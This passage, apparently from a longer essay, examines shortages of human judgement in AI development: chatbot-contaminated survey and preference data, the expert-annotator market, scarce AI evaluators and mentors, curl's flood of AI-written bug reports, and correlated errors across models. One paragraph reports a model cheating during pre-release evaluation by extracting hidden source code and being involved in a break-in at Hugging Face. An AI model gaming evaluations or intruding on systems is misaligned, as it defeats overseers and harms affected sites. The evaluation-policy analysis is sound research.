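A much lower estimate comes from a study that Prolific paid for and partly staffed. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a person, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, so the lead author, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, thinks most came from scripted bots rather than chatbots.

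| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rilla and colleagues, pilot | People who copied or pasted on one page | 45% |
| Rilla and colleagues, main study | People who tried to, with copying blocked | 4.7% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | People whose answers they could not have typed | About 9% |
| Prolific's study, 12 companies | Responses probably not written by a person | Under 1% |
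| Prolific's study, Mechanical Turk | The same | About 16% |

Prolific's detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. That is encouraging, but the samples are small enough that the true error rate could still be about 2%. The AI surveys came from only five systems, and the study used participants with high approval ratings. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that a chatbot could complete surveys undetected, points out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine its detector.

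Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, make the opposite complaint, that Westwood withheld the code behind his own findings. (Gordon is a co-author, and another co-author used to advise Prolific. The journal that had published Westwood rejected their reply.) They argue that people who get help from a chatbot, people who hand a survey over to an AI agent, and agents that run accounts with no human involved are separate problems. This distinction seems to explain much of the gap between the estimates. Prolific's study looked for responses that no person wrote, while the keystroke study also detected people who read the question and pasted in an answer. For preference data, the higher figures are more relevant, because a choice made by a chatbot isn't a human preference even if a person holds the account.

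### Checking answers without an answer key

Choosing between two answers takes one click, so the buyer can't tell from keystrokes who made the choice. The buyer also can't check the choice against a correct answer, because the buyer is asking for the annotator's opinion. Peer prediction avoids the need for a correct answer by comparing annotators with one another. If two people both read the answers carefully, their choices should agree more often than they would by chance.

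Simply counting agreements would reward cheating, because two annotators who copy from the same chatbot agree nearly all the time. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, correct for this. The buyer asks a language model to make the same choices, sorts the questions by the model's choice, and looks for agreement within each group. An annotator's score is

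(rate of agreement with a peer on the same question) − (rate of agreement when the two answers come from different questions)

Suppose the buyer's model preferred answer A on a group of questions. Two careful annotators each choose A on 70% of them and agree with each other on 80%. Comparing one annotator's answers with the other's answers to different questions gives 58% agreement by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). Their score is the difference between the two rates, 0.22. Two annotators who copy from a similar model each report A on 95% of the questions, with random exceptions. They agree 90.5% of the time on both the same and different questions, so their score is zero.

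Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an open set of 10,461 comparisons of model answers, after replacing some of the annotators with simulated cheats. They measured how often a randomly chosen real annotator scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat. The rate was 85% for the new method and 65% to 70% for four older ones, while guessing would give 50%. In the worst tenth of trials, the older methods fell to 45% or lower, so they rated cheats above real annotators more often than not.

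The check works best when the buyer's model resembles the one the cheats use. It can't reliably catch someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's. Some real annotators scored below the average cheat. An honest person with unusual tastes might too, because the score depends on agreement, which is a problem in a tool for collecting preferences. Using the scores to estimate how much of a dataset is genuine, or to decide whom to check again, would be safer than using them to refuse payment.

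Some answers would mean very little even if every chatbot were removed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no settled opinion on questions of value and make one up because the form requires an answer. In an analysis of open datasets, they found that dropping the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. It also moved average ratings by 13 points out of 100. This doesn't prove that the remaining verdicts were right, since consistent annotators may simply hold different views. But it does mean that the number of judgements is a poor measure of how much information a pool can supply. Asking the same person twice, with the wording or order changed, would reveal more but take more of their time.

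### The market for expert annotators

AI developers now spend heavily on people with professional training. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and scientists to write tasks and judge answers. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, according to a Chinese report on financial documents obtained by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). About 91% came from companies that build foundation models. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that a rival, Handshake, was earning nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million in January.

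The same vendors serve competing developers. Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that AI laboratories and other businesses "draw on the same expert network". The six largest Chinese laboratories also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor hopes to win more Chinese laboratories as clients. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* describes how the founders of two rival vendors have criticised Mercor for selling to China. Foody denies helping anyone copy American models.

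Mercor says its network includes more than five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. But only about 30,000 of them, fewer than one in 160, work through it in a typical week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about the company's contractors. Mechanical Turk has a similar gap between registered and active workers.

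The top of this market shows signs of a labor shortage. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering that rate to civil rights lawyers. Elsewhere there seem to be more workers than work. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. If about 30,000 contractors a week also worked in the first half of the year, they earned an average of about $525 a week each, or roughly five hours' pay at $100 an hour.

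One contractor in the 凤凰网 feature, a writer who goes by Katya, joined several hundred people on a project that paused two days after she started. A few days later, a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, lists waiting for work, unpaid training and sudden loss of access among the complaints of American data workers.

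Advertised pay varies too much for annotation to be a single market with a general shortage. On December 4, 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compared platforms' median rates for roles open to US residents. In a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered more than four times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, the rates ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. Some of this variation must reflect different jobs listed under the same heading. Even so, capping all annotation to ration a few kinds of specialist would restrict many people who want more hours.

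Buyers have also become choosier. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a feature on Chinese data companies, reports that model developers now train with and without a purchased dataset to see whether it helps, and blacklist vendors whose data turn out to be poor. It also mentions reports of experts putting their names to synthetic data, and of buyers paying for exclusive rights to a dataset. Exclusive rights create a shortage that sharing the data would avoid. If five developers need the same ten hours of a surgeon's judgement, giving each an exclusive dataset takes fifty hours of work instead of ten.

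When many clients depend on one vendor, its problems affect them all. Hackers attacked Mercor in March 2026, and 虎嗅网 puts the leak at four terabytes. Meta suspended its work with the company, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) describes Meta as a lost client. Psychologists faced a milder version of this in 2016, when Amazon raised its fees for everyone running studies on Mechanical Turk.

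### What model-generated feedback changes

Language models can also make judgements, and these are not scarce in the same way, because a developer can generate as many as its computing power allows. This changes people's work. Katya and her colleagues wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. A model can then use such a list to grade any number of new answers. Each task takes several hours of expert time, but the expert doesn't have to read every answer the model grades.

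In some fields, developers don't need a human judge. A program can test whether code runs, for example. Mercor has bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds simulated software environments where models learn by completing tasks. No equally clear test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to define good work.

Model judgements cannot fully replace human ones. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4's choices at first seemed to share more information with a human's than two human experts' choices did with each other. After the researchers accounted for what a second run of GPT-4 would have said, the two humans clearly had more in common, which means they agreed about something the model had missed. Those tests used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may miss less. That would reduce the need for human annotators but make copied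 answers harder to detect.

Mercor expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, and other businesses that customise models to provide most of the remainder. If so, many smaller users would replace today's few large ones. Each would then notice less of how its own hiring affects the others, as in the invented fishery.

### Testing five rules

A limit on the total hours that developers may buy would conserve nothing, because unused hours don't carry over. A limit on how often one person may answer the same kind of question makes more sense, because it would protect fresh reactions. Robinson and colleagues suggest something similar for psychology, either excluding the most experienced workers or reserving places for people at each level of experience. But the people who depend most on the work would lose the most. On Mechanical Turk, holding the busiest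 5.7% of workers to an equal share of tasks would cut their work by about 86%, and everyone else would have to do 63% more. For expert work the limit would be a mistake, since it would remove people just as they became good at the job.

Enforcing such a limit across vendors would require a shared registry of who has done what. Psychologists can already build one on a small scale, because TurkPrime lets researchers block any list of workers, and laboratories can exchange their lists. AI vendors might be less willing to share theirs, as their lists of experts are among their main assets. Workers also have reason to worry, because a shared registry could easily become a blacklist. Most of those in the 凤凰网 feature asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Mercor's breach also suggests that keeping everyone in the industry in a single database would be unsafe.

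Setting a sensible quota requires an estimate of how many experts there are. Two vendors could produce this estimate by sharing only their headcounts and the number of experts they have in common. Suppose one has 30,000 active experts, another has 20,000, and 6,000 work for both. Capture–recapture then gives a total of about 100,000. Existing encryption methods would let the vendors count the overlap without showing each other any names. The estimate would probably be too low, because the keenest people sign up with many vendors, but repeating it every few months would show whether the pool was growing. Separate estimates for lawyers, biologists and programmers would show which fields had a real shortage.

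Disclosure also takes little effort. A developer could publish how many people judged its data, how many hours they worked, and how it checked for copied answers. Asking workers to declare their use of AI is less promising, since up to 24% of workers in one experiment used it despite being asked not to. Vendors could also tell workers more. Managers never told Katya whose model she was training, so she could not know whether she was judging the same one for two vendors.

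Pay standards are easier to justify as fairness to workers than as a way to conserve the supply of workers. On Mechanical Turk, higher pay sped up recruitment but did not enlarge the pool of workers or, in most studies, improve the data. However, the typical wage there was about $5.50 an hour, and those studies compared buyers competing for the same workers. Raising pay across the whole market might attract people who would otherwise not do this work. For specialists, notice before a project is cancelled could matter as much as the hourly rate, since people who can't plan around the income have good reason to look elsewhere.

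A jointly funded open dataset would make the best use of free copying. Suppose a set of judgements costs $1 million to collect and is worth $400,000 to each of five developers. None would buy it alone, but if they split the cost, each pays $200,000 and comes out $200,000 ahead. However, a developer does better still if the other four pay and it downloads the result. A public funder could avoid this problem, or the developers could agree in advance that nobody pays until all five have signed. The pumpers of West Basin made a similar agreement, with an 80% threshold.

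Open datasets already exist, including the 10,461 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues used, each judged by four people. A new one could repeat some questions with different wording to show which opinions were stable. But its mistakes would spread to everyone who trained on it, and its answers would come from models that soon went out of date. A common fund therefore suits questions that many developers share, such as what people consider harmful or rude. Each developer would still have to hire people to judge its newest model's answers, which nobody else has seen yet.

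## Red-team and evaluator talent

Expert testers are much harder to find than ordinary annotators. Their skill takes years to acquire, and they mostly learn it from people who already have it. A company that hires an experienced tester from an independent organisation also reduces that organisation's ability to train a replacement, much as catching a breeding fish also removes its future offspring.

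### Small teams and short testing windows

METR had 35 staff in the summer of 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow to many times that size but couldn't find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, wanted the whole field to be ten times larger.

Low pay doesn't seem to explain METR's vacancies. Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job listing from March, gives METR's range as $285,548 to $503,116 a year. An older, undated advertisement from METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. The jobs may differ, but the bottom of the newer range is about 80% higher and the top nearly 40% higher. If an employer raises pay that much and still has vacancies, either suitable people are rare or the employer is very choosy, and we can't tell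 which from METR's vacancies alone.

Demand for evaluators also comes in bursts. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found that it repeatedly cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code to look for answers. In July the same model was involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI said it would invite METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to investigate. In a team of 35, an investigation like that probably delays other work.

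Available evaluators often can't do their job properly. Some told Axios they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to it with other testers, and the developer limits the number of requests. Radio users face the same kind of congestion. Suppose five teams share a connection that allows 100,000 test runs a day. In a five-day window, each team gets 100,000 runs, and doubling its staff wouldn't add any. Tripling either the window or the daily limit would give each team 300,000.

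The developer could make either change almost at once, whereas training more evaluators takes years. But evaluators have little power to demand either one. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". He said this is why testing windows are short and access is limited. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues for testing models during training, because a misaligned model could do harm before its release. Earlier testing might also spread the work more evenly over the year.

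### Many fellows and few mentors

Plenty of people want to enter the field. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of hiring in the field, between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to complete AI safety research fellowships that year. That is around 60 to 70 times METR's staff, though most fellows won't become evaluators. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and a good number still take fewer people than they have room for.

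MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, since each can mentor only a few juniors before supervision gets worse. Employers therefore look for people who can work alone from the start, and give more weight to a recommendation from a colleague they know than to a degree or a publication. The interviews collected impressions and did not count vacancies, and MATS itself depends on donations for training. Still, a shortage of mentors would explain how the field can have too many applicants and too few staff at once.

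Security skills may be especially scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which AI companies asked for them in nearly half of their vacancies on one specialist job board, yet very few programmes teach AI security. The same review points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. Organisations could hire experienced managers from other fields to plan projects and review progress, giving their own experts more time to teach what only they know. Hiring these managers would probably help sooner than starting another fellowship.

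### What happens when companies hire the mentors

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose 100 senior evaluators work for independent bodies. Each supervises two juniors at a time, and training takes four years, so each senior trains the equivalent of half a junior a year. Half of those juniors stay and become senior evaluators, which adds 25% to the pool each year. Since 5% of seniors retire or change field annually, the pool grows by 20% a year if no AI company hires from it.

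If companies hire H senior evaluators a year, the number E changes to

1.2E − H

in the following year. The pool stays the same size when H is 20.

| Hired away each year | Evaluators after 5 years | Evaluators after 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 249 | 516 |
| 15 | 137 | 204 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 63 | none |

A difference of ten hires a year determines whether the pool doubles or disappears. Even if companies take 20 mentors this year and none afterwards, the independent bodies will have 50 fewer evaluators in five years than they otherwise would, because those 20 would have trained others.

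The formula is too simple in several ways. Companies would probably hire fewer people as the pool shrank. If they took a quarter of it each year instead of a fixed 25 people, 63 evaluators would remain after nine years. It also ignores the four-year delay in training. For a while, juniors who had nearly finished training would keep filling vacancies, so the pool would look healthier than it was.

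The biggest objection is that people move in more than one direction. High pay attracts newcomers, and staff at AI companies sometimes leave for independent bodies, as Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to found METR. In the illustration, five experienced arrivals a year, perhaps from AI companies or fields such as network security, would be enough to hold the pool at 100 while companies hired 25. Higher pay helps much more if it attracts people who already have most of the skills than if it only brings in more applicants who need a mentor, since fellowships already turn most such applicants away.

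Barnes's move is only one case, and estimating the return flow would require counting moves in both directions. METR's president, Chris Painter, says in the 金融界 article that METR pays salaries close to those at AI companies but can't offer shares. Painter thinks more company staff might join if governments set clear rules for evaluation. A possible stock market listing gives employees a reason to stay at a company, but those who have already sold their shares may find it easier to accept a job that doesn't offer any.

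A mentor who moves to a company may keep training people there. The number of experts then doesn't fall, but a larger share of them work for the companies whose models need testing. That may be acceptable to someone who mainly wants competent safety work, but it is a serious loss for a regulator or customer who wants an outside judgement.

Fisheries can protect breeding fish by banning their capture, but mentors have careers of their own. A hiring quota would keep some mentors in worse-paid jobs for other people's benefit, and an agreement between companies not to recruit them could break competition law. The illustration is a better argument for increasing the supply of mentors than for restricting where they work.

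### Lovett's prediction about professional expertise

*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) makes a related argument about the loss of junior jobs in professions generally, though it does not discuss AI evaluators. For decades, firms trained beginners because they needed someone to do routine work, which also gave the profession a supply of future experts. If AI does the routine work, a firm can cut those jobs, keep all the savings, and later hire experts whom other firms trained.

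Every firm can reason this way, and for years none will notice a problem. Experts take five to 20 years to develop, so the number available today depends on hiring decisions made long ago. Lovett calculates that if firms began cutting junior jobs in 2023, the shortage of experienced staff would appear between about 2030 and 2045. By then firms might need these experts to check the AI's work. Beginners who work with AI may learn to spot obvious errors without gaining the knowledge to recognise a plausible but wrong answer.

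Lovett calls this a structural prediction and says that nobody has yet observed a whole profession losing its expertise, but the early evidence is suggestive. A payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Lovett cites, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other groups between October 2022 and September 2025. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8%. Another study found that doctors who had used AI to detect growths during bowel examinations became less accurate without it.

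However, Lovett cites Danish research that found generative AI had no effect on earnings or recorded hours in its first two years. A trial with doctors found that AI could improve their diagnoses when the procedure made them engage with the AI's reasoning. A decline in the number of young people in a job also doesn't show that those who remain are learning less.

The prediction could apply to evaluators, because the people MATS interviewed expected demand for juniors who carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. In the illustration, if each senior supervised one junior instead of two, the pool would grow by 7.5% a year instead of 20%, and companies could hire only seven people a year without shrinking it. The loss of junior jobs and the loss of mentors would therefore worsen each other. Fellowships may soften the effect by giving beginners some experience outside an ordinary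 job, although many last only a few months.

Lovett treats a profession's expertise as a commons that can decline but, unlike a fishery, is non-rivalrous in access. A particular engineer's working week is subtractable, but Lovett worries mainly that nobody pays to train the next engineer. That is closer to the problem of funding a public good, and the suggested policies fit it. They include training subsidies, tax credits, matching funds and voluntary credentials, and they do not limit how many experts a firm may hire.

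### The exhausted reviewers of curl

The software project curl, whose data-transfer program runs on billions of devices, has already run short of expert reviewers. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), by project lead Daniel Stenberg, describes a seven-person security team that received about two reports of possible flaws a week. Three or four members reviewed each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it. Some had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all their time.

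About a fifth of that year's reports were what Stenberg calls AI slop, and only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Since 2019, the project had paid more than $90,000 for reports of 81 real vulnerabilities. Language models made it easy to send in a guess and hope for a reward, and reviewers had to check each guess.

curl tried several remedies, which LWN lists. It asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four honest answers they stopped admitting it. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. In January 2026 the project announced the end of its payments.

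The bad reports mostly disappeared, but the work increased. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says that reports are now typically accurate, though far too wordy, and that ignoring real flaws because AI found them would leave users unsafe. In a talk that October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg said that assessing a report took hours to days and that better reports took longer. A reviewer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but must carefully study one about a subtle mistake in a real function.

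Stenberg (2026) writes in *Daniel's week* that about ten new reports arrived every day for several days that month. Based on the time per report that Stenberg gave in 2025, ten reports take 15 to 120 hours of work, shared among seven people. Duplicates must take less time, but even the low end is more than two hours a day for each team member, including those who work on curl in their spare time.

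Unanswered reports pile up, and overworked people may leave, taking their knowledge of the code with them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg writes that all the key maintainers feel overloaded and that the project must change its procedures to survive.

curl has since rationed its reviewers' time much as a fishery rations its catch. It closed to vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026, like a fishery with a closed season. In October it cut the number of proposed code changes that one contributor may have open at once to two. It also moved reports of low and medium severity to a public page, where outsiders can help to assess them. More than 90% of recent submissions had fallen below high severity, so this could bring in a lot of help. Publishing a flaw before the project has fixed it does give attackers some warning, which is why the serious ones stay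 private.

Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, treat reviewers' time as a commons and turn Ostrom's design principles into rules for software projects. Contributors would have to show how they tested a change before anyone reviewed it. Maintainers would return incomplete work and limit how much repeat offenders could submit. The paper also asks employers to give junior developers paid time to review code alongside experienced colleagues, which would help train future reviewers. The proposed rules still need a trial, and the paper's evidence comes partly from 1,154 online posts in threads where developers used the phrase "AI slop". Such threads attract people with complaints, so they are better evidence of what the problem looks like than of how common it is.

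### Training levies and mentoring in kind

A training levy would work like West Basin's pumping charge. AI companies would pay into a training fund according to how many evaluators they employ. Britain has had a broader levy since 2017. Employers pay 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million and can claim the money back for approved apprenticeships. In England, apprenticeship starts fell by about a quarter in the first full academic year after the levy began, and some employers used their funds to train existing staff. Other changes to apprenticeships happened at the same time, but a levy doesn't guarantee more beginners.

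Barnes says money isn't the main constraint for AI evaluators, and a levy that only paid for more fellowships would send more people to the same few mentors. It would do more good if it bought mentors' time. For example, a company that hired a senior evaluator could let that person keep supervising one junior at an independent body.

In the illustration, if companies hire 25 people a year and each of them keeps supervising one junior, the pool of independent evaluators dips to about 92 and is back above 100 by the fifth year. Without that supervision, it would have fallen to 63 by then. This assumes that the companies keep their promise every year and that people with demanding new jobs can still teach well.

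This arrangement also gives companies influence over the people who will later test their models. A junior may hesitate to criticise a former mentor's employer. Assigning juniors to mentors from companies they won't be testing would reduce the problem, but there are only a handful of leading developers, so there may be few alternatives.

### Accreditation

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an accreditation programme for people who audit AI companies, with several grades and separate endorsements for specialities. An "auditor of auditors" would be able to withdraw accreditation. It is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit listed American companies.

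Accreditation might ease the shortage by making good people easier to recognise, but it wouldn't make anyone an expert, and a strict standard would at first reduce the number of people who could legally or credibly do the work. Employers in the MATS interviews relied on recommendations from colleagues they knew, which shuts out capable people without those connections. MATS suggests that mentors write structured assessments of every fellow, covering qualities such as independence and speed. An accreditation body could use similar assessments, although a test that many people prepare for will eventually have some of the same problems as an AI benchmark.

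Brundage and colleagues also want rules that protect auditors' independence, including a cooling-off period for anyone who moves between an AI company and an auditor in either direction. This would slow the loss of evaluators to companies, but it would also slow moves from companies to auditors, which are one of the few quick ways to add experienced people. A narrower rule could let former company staff start work at once but bar them from auditing their former employer for a year or two.

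The paper sets out four levels of assurance. It recommends the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers, and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole, so each audit would need more expert time. Several co-authors work for organisations that test or audit AI and would gain from more auditing, yet the paper warns against expanding too fast. It says the number of auditors must grow rapidly without a loss of quality, which will be hard while mentors are scarce.

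### Pooled tests and shared findings

Pooling would let a few experts serve more developers. Suppose designing a test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon takes 800 hours of expert time, and running it on one model takes 200. Five developers would need 5,000 hours if each commissioned its own test, but 1,800 if they shared one design. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations form consortia when none has all the necessary skills. A small group of biologists could then work on many audits without each auditor having to hire its own.

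Sharing results can save time as well. Baltes and colleagues report that different people ran the same AI tools and sent the same bugs to the Linux kernel's security mailing list, which Linus Torvalds called "almost entirely unmanageable". A shared register of faults would let testers check whether someone had already found a fault. Access would have to be limited, because a list of working attacks would also help attackers.

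Some duplication is worthwhile, though. If two red teams work separately, the overlap in their findings can be used to estimate how many faults both have missed. Suppose one team finds 30 faults and the other 20, with 12 in common. The capture–recapture formula gives a total of 30 × 20 / 12, or 50. The teams have found 38 different faults between them, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, since both teams will tend to find the easy ones. Sharing everything from the first day would make this estimate impossible, so the teams could keep their findings separate during the test and compare them at the end.

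### Automated red-teaming

Software can look for faults faster than any human team can. On November 5, 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl a single email about 45 possible vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, notes that the report included ways to reproduce the flaws and, in many cases, suggested fixes. The project had asked for the scan, and Stenberg thinks others with similar tools would probably have found the same flaws.

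People still have to decide which findings matter. Suppose a tester spends 60% of the working week finding possible faults and 40% judging them. If software did all the finding, the tester could spend the whole week judging, but would still get through at most 2.5 times as many faults (1/0.4). The rest would wait in a queue. In the October talk, Stenberg described AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context.

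The limit will rise if models get better at judging, which may well happen soon. Even now, a working demonstration of a flaw saves a reviewer much of the work of confirming it. Baltes and colleagues suggest using AI first for tasks whose results people can check quickly, such as grouping duplicate reports. A project would let the software close reports on its own only after measuring how often it made mistakes. Companies that run large scans could also pay for some of the review, since otherwise they gain a safer product or good publicity while unpaid maintainers do much of the work.

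### When a developer can't find an evaluator

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already allows for a shortage of evaluators. In its July 2025 version, developers that sign the safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they started looking early and still couldn't appoint anyone suitable. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a reasonable search. A developer that finds no one must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

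Some exemption for developers who can't find qualified testers is sensible, because a strict requirement could block a fairly safe model or push developers to hire unqualified testers. But a search can also fail because the developer offers poor terms. Few good evaluators will accept five days of access over a crowded connection, and their refusals may be mistaken for a shortage. The exemption also gives a company less reason to care about the pool of independent evaluators. If it hires the only available specialist, its next search is more likely to fail, which could qualify it for the exemption.

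The European Commission's AI Office could reduce this problem by asking developers to report what pay, access and time they offered, and why candidates refused. It could then publish the number of failed searches in each speciality. Repeated failures despite good terms would show funders where to train more people. The office would have a reason to reject the exemption if the developer had offered poor terms.

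## When sharing spreads faults instead of using something up

A developer who copies a preference dataset also copies its mistakes. If many developers rely on one safety test, a fault that the test misses can survive in all their models. The harm in both cases is that the models fail together, which a model of depletion does not capture because nothing runs out.

One of the prompts in *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a set of safety tests drawn from several languages and cultures, shows cubes of camphor, which is poisonous, and asks in Tamil, "Can I eat this?" All three leading commercial models in the trial mistook the cubes for sugar, so a user who checked one model's answer against the other two would have been no safer.

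### How often five models fail together

Suppose five models each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss a given fault is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If a single common cause produces every miss, all five miss the same faults, and the probability rises to one in ten.

For an intermediate case, suppose something in the models' shared data hides 2% of faults from all five, and they miss other faults independently. To miss 10% overall, each model must miss 8 of the other 98 faults in every hundred. The chance that all five miss a fault is then

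0.02 + 0.98 × (8/98)⁵

or about one in 50. Only a fifth of each model's misses have a common cause, but joint failure is 2,000 times as likely as it would be with independent models. Adding more models with the same gap in their data can't bring the figure below 2%.

| Share of each model's misses that have a common cause | All five miss the same fault |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
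| 20% | 1 in 50 |
| 50% | 1 in 20 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

Researchers usually measure overlap between pairs of models. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out, is

p₁p₂ + ρ√( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. In the intermediate case ρ is 0.18, and any two models both miss 2.7% of faults. But the same ρ is consistent with very different failure rates in a larger group. If the overlap arose because faults varied smoothly in difficulty, with none hidden from every model, only about one fault in 400 might get past all five models.

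### Measured overlap between models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 harder questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%, respectively. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong.

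Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers would tempt almost anyone and some questions are harder than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same leaderboards using the method exam boards use to estimate each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some of it turned slightly negative. However, the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot they all share looks like a set of hard questions. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found hardly any overlap. Overlap appeared only as they added other companies' models. They couldn't say which explanation was right for HELM.

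Someone who uses one model to check another has the same problem under either explanation. But the choice of remedy depends on the explanation, because more varied data may not help with questions that are hard for any model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoided this problem by using disagreement among 100 people to measure how hard each item was. Nine models from seven companies judged how two sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine disagreed with the human majority, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap in accuracy between this panel and an independent one, or 14% when measured on a finer scale. In about half of the errors on those 51 items, a model labeled a pair as contradictory when most people didn't, which suggests a shared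 bias.

Kohli also calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth. For n judges the formula is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges can't raise this figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The figure for human annotators was 5.8, but the human majority also served as the answer key, which may have favoured them.

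Much larger groups of models also fail together. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 67 models from 21 companies all failed the same 5.2% of problems on a mathematics test and 7.9% of a set of coding tasks. The mathematics figure represents only 17 problems, a few of which could have faulty answer keys, but it is more than twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models, as one would expect if some of the failures had a common cause. On each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, at least one model was right, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 12.7% of the same questions. Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all the models share because, with 67 models choosing from a few options, one will often guess correctly.

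Studies of open-ended writing measure a looser kind of similarity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 prompts, then used software to score how close the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, models mostly called it a river, and a second, smaller group of answers used the image of a weaver.

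Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that two answers to the same prompt score as similar, typically 0.70 to 0.72, even when their ideas differ. But the original study's answers passed a stricter threshold of 0.8 two to three times as often as such pairs, so part of the effect remains. They also point out that the study didn't compare models with people. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, made that comparison for mathematics exercises and feedback on essays. They found that models' texts were 78% more alike in wording than people's, and 51% more alike in meaning.

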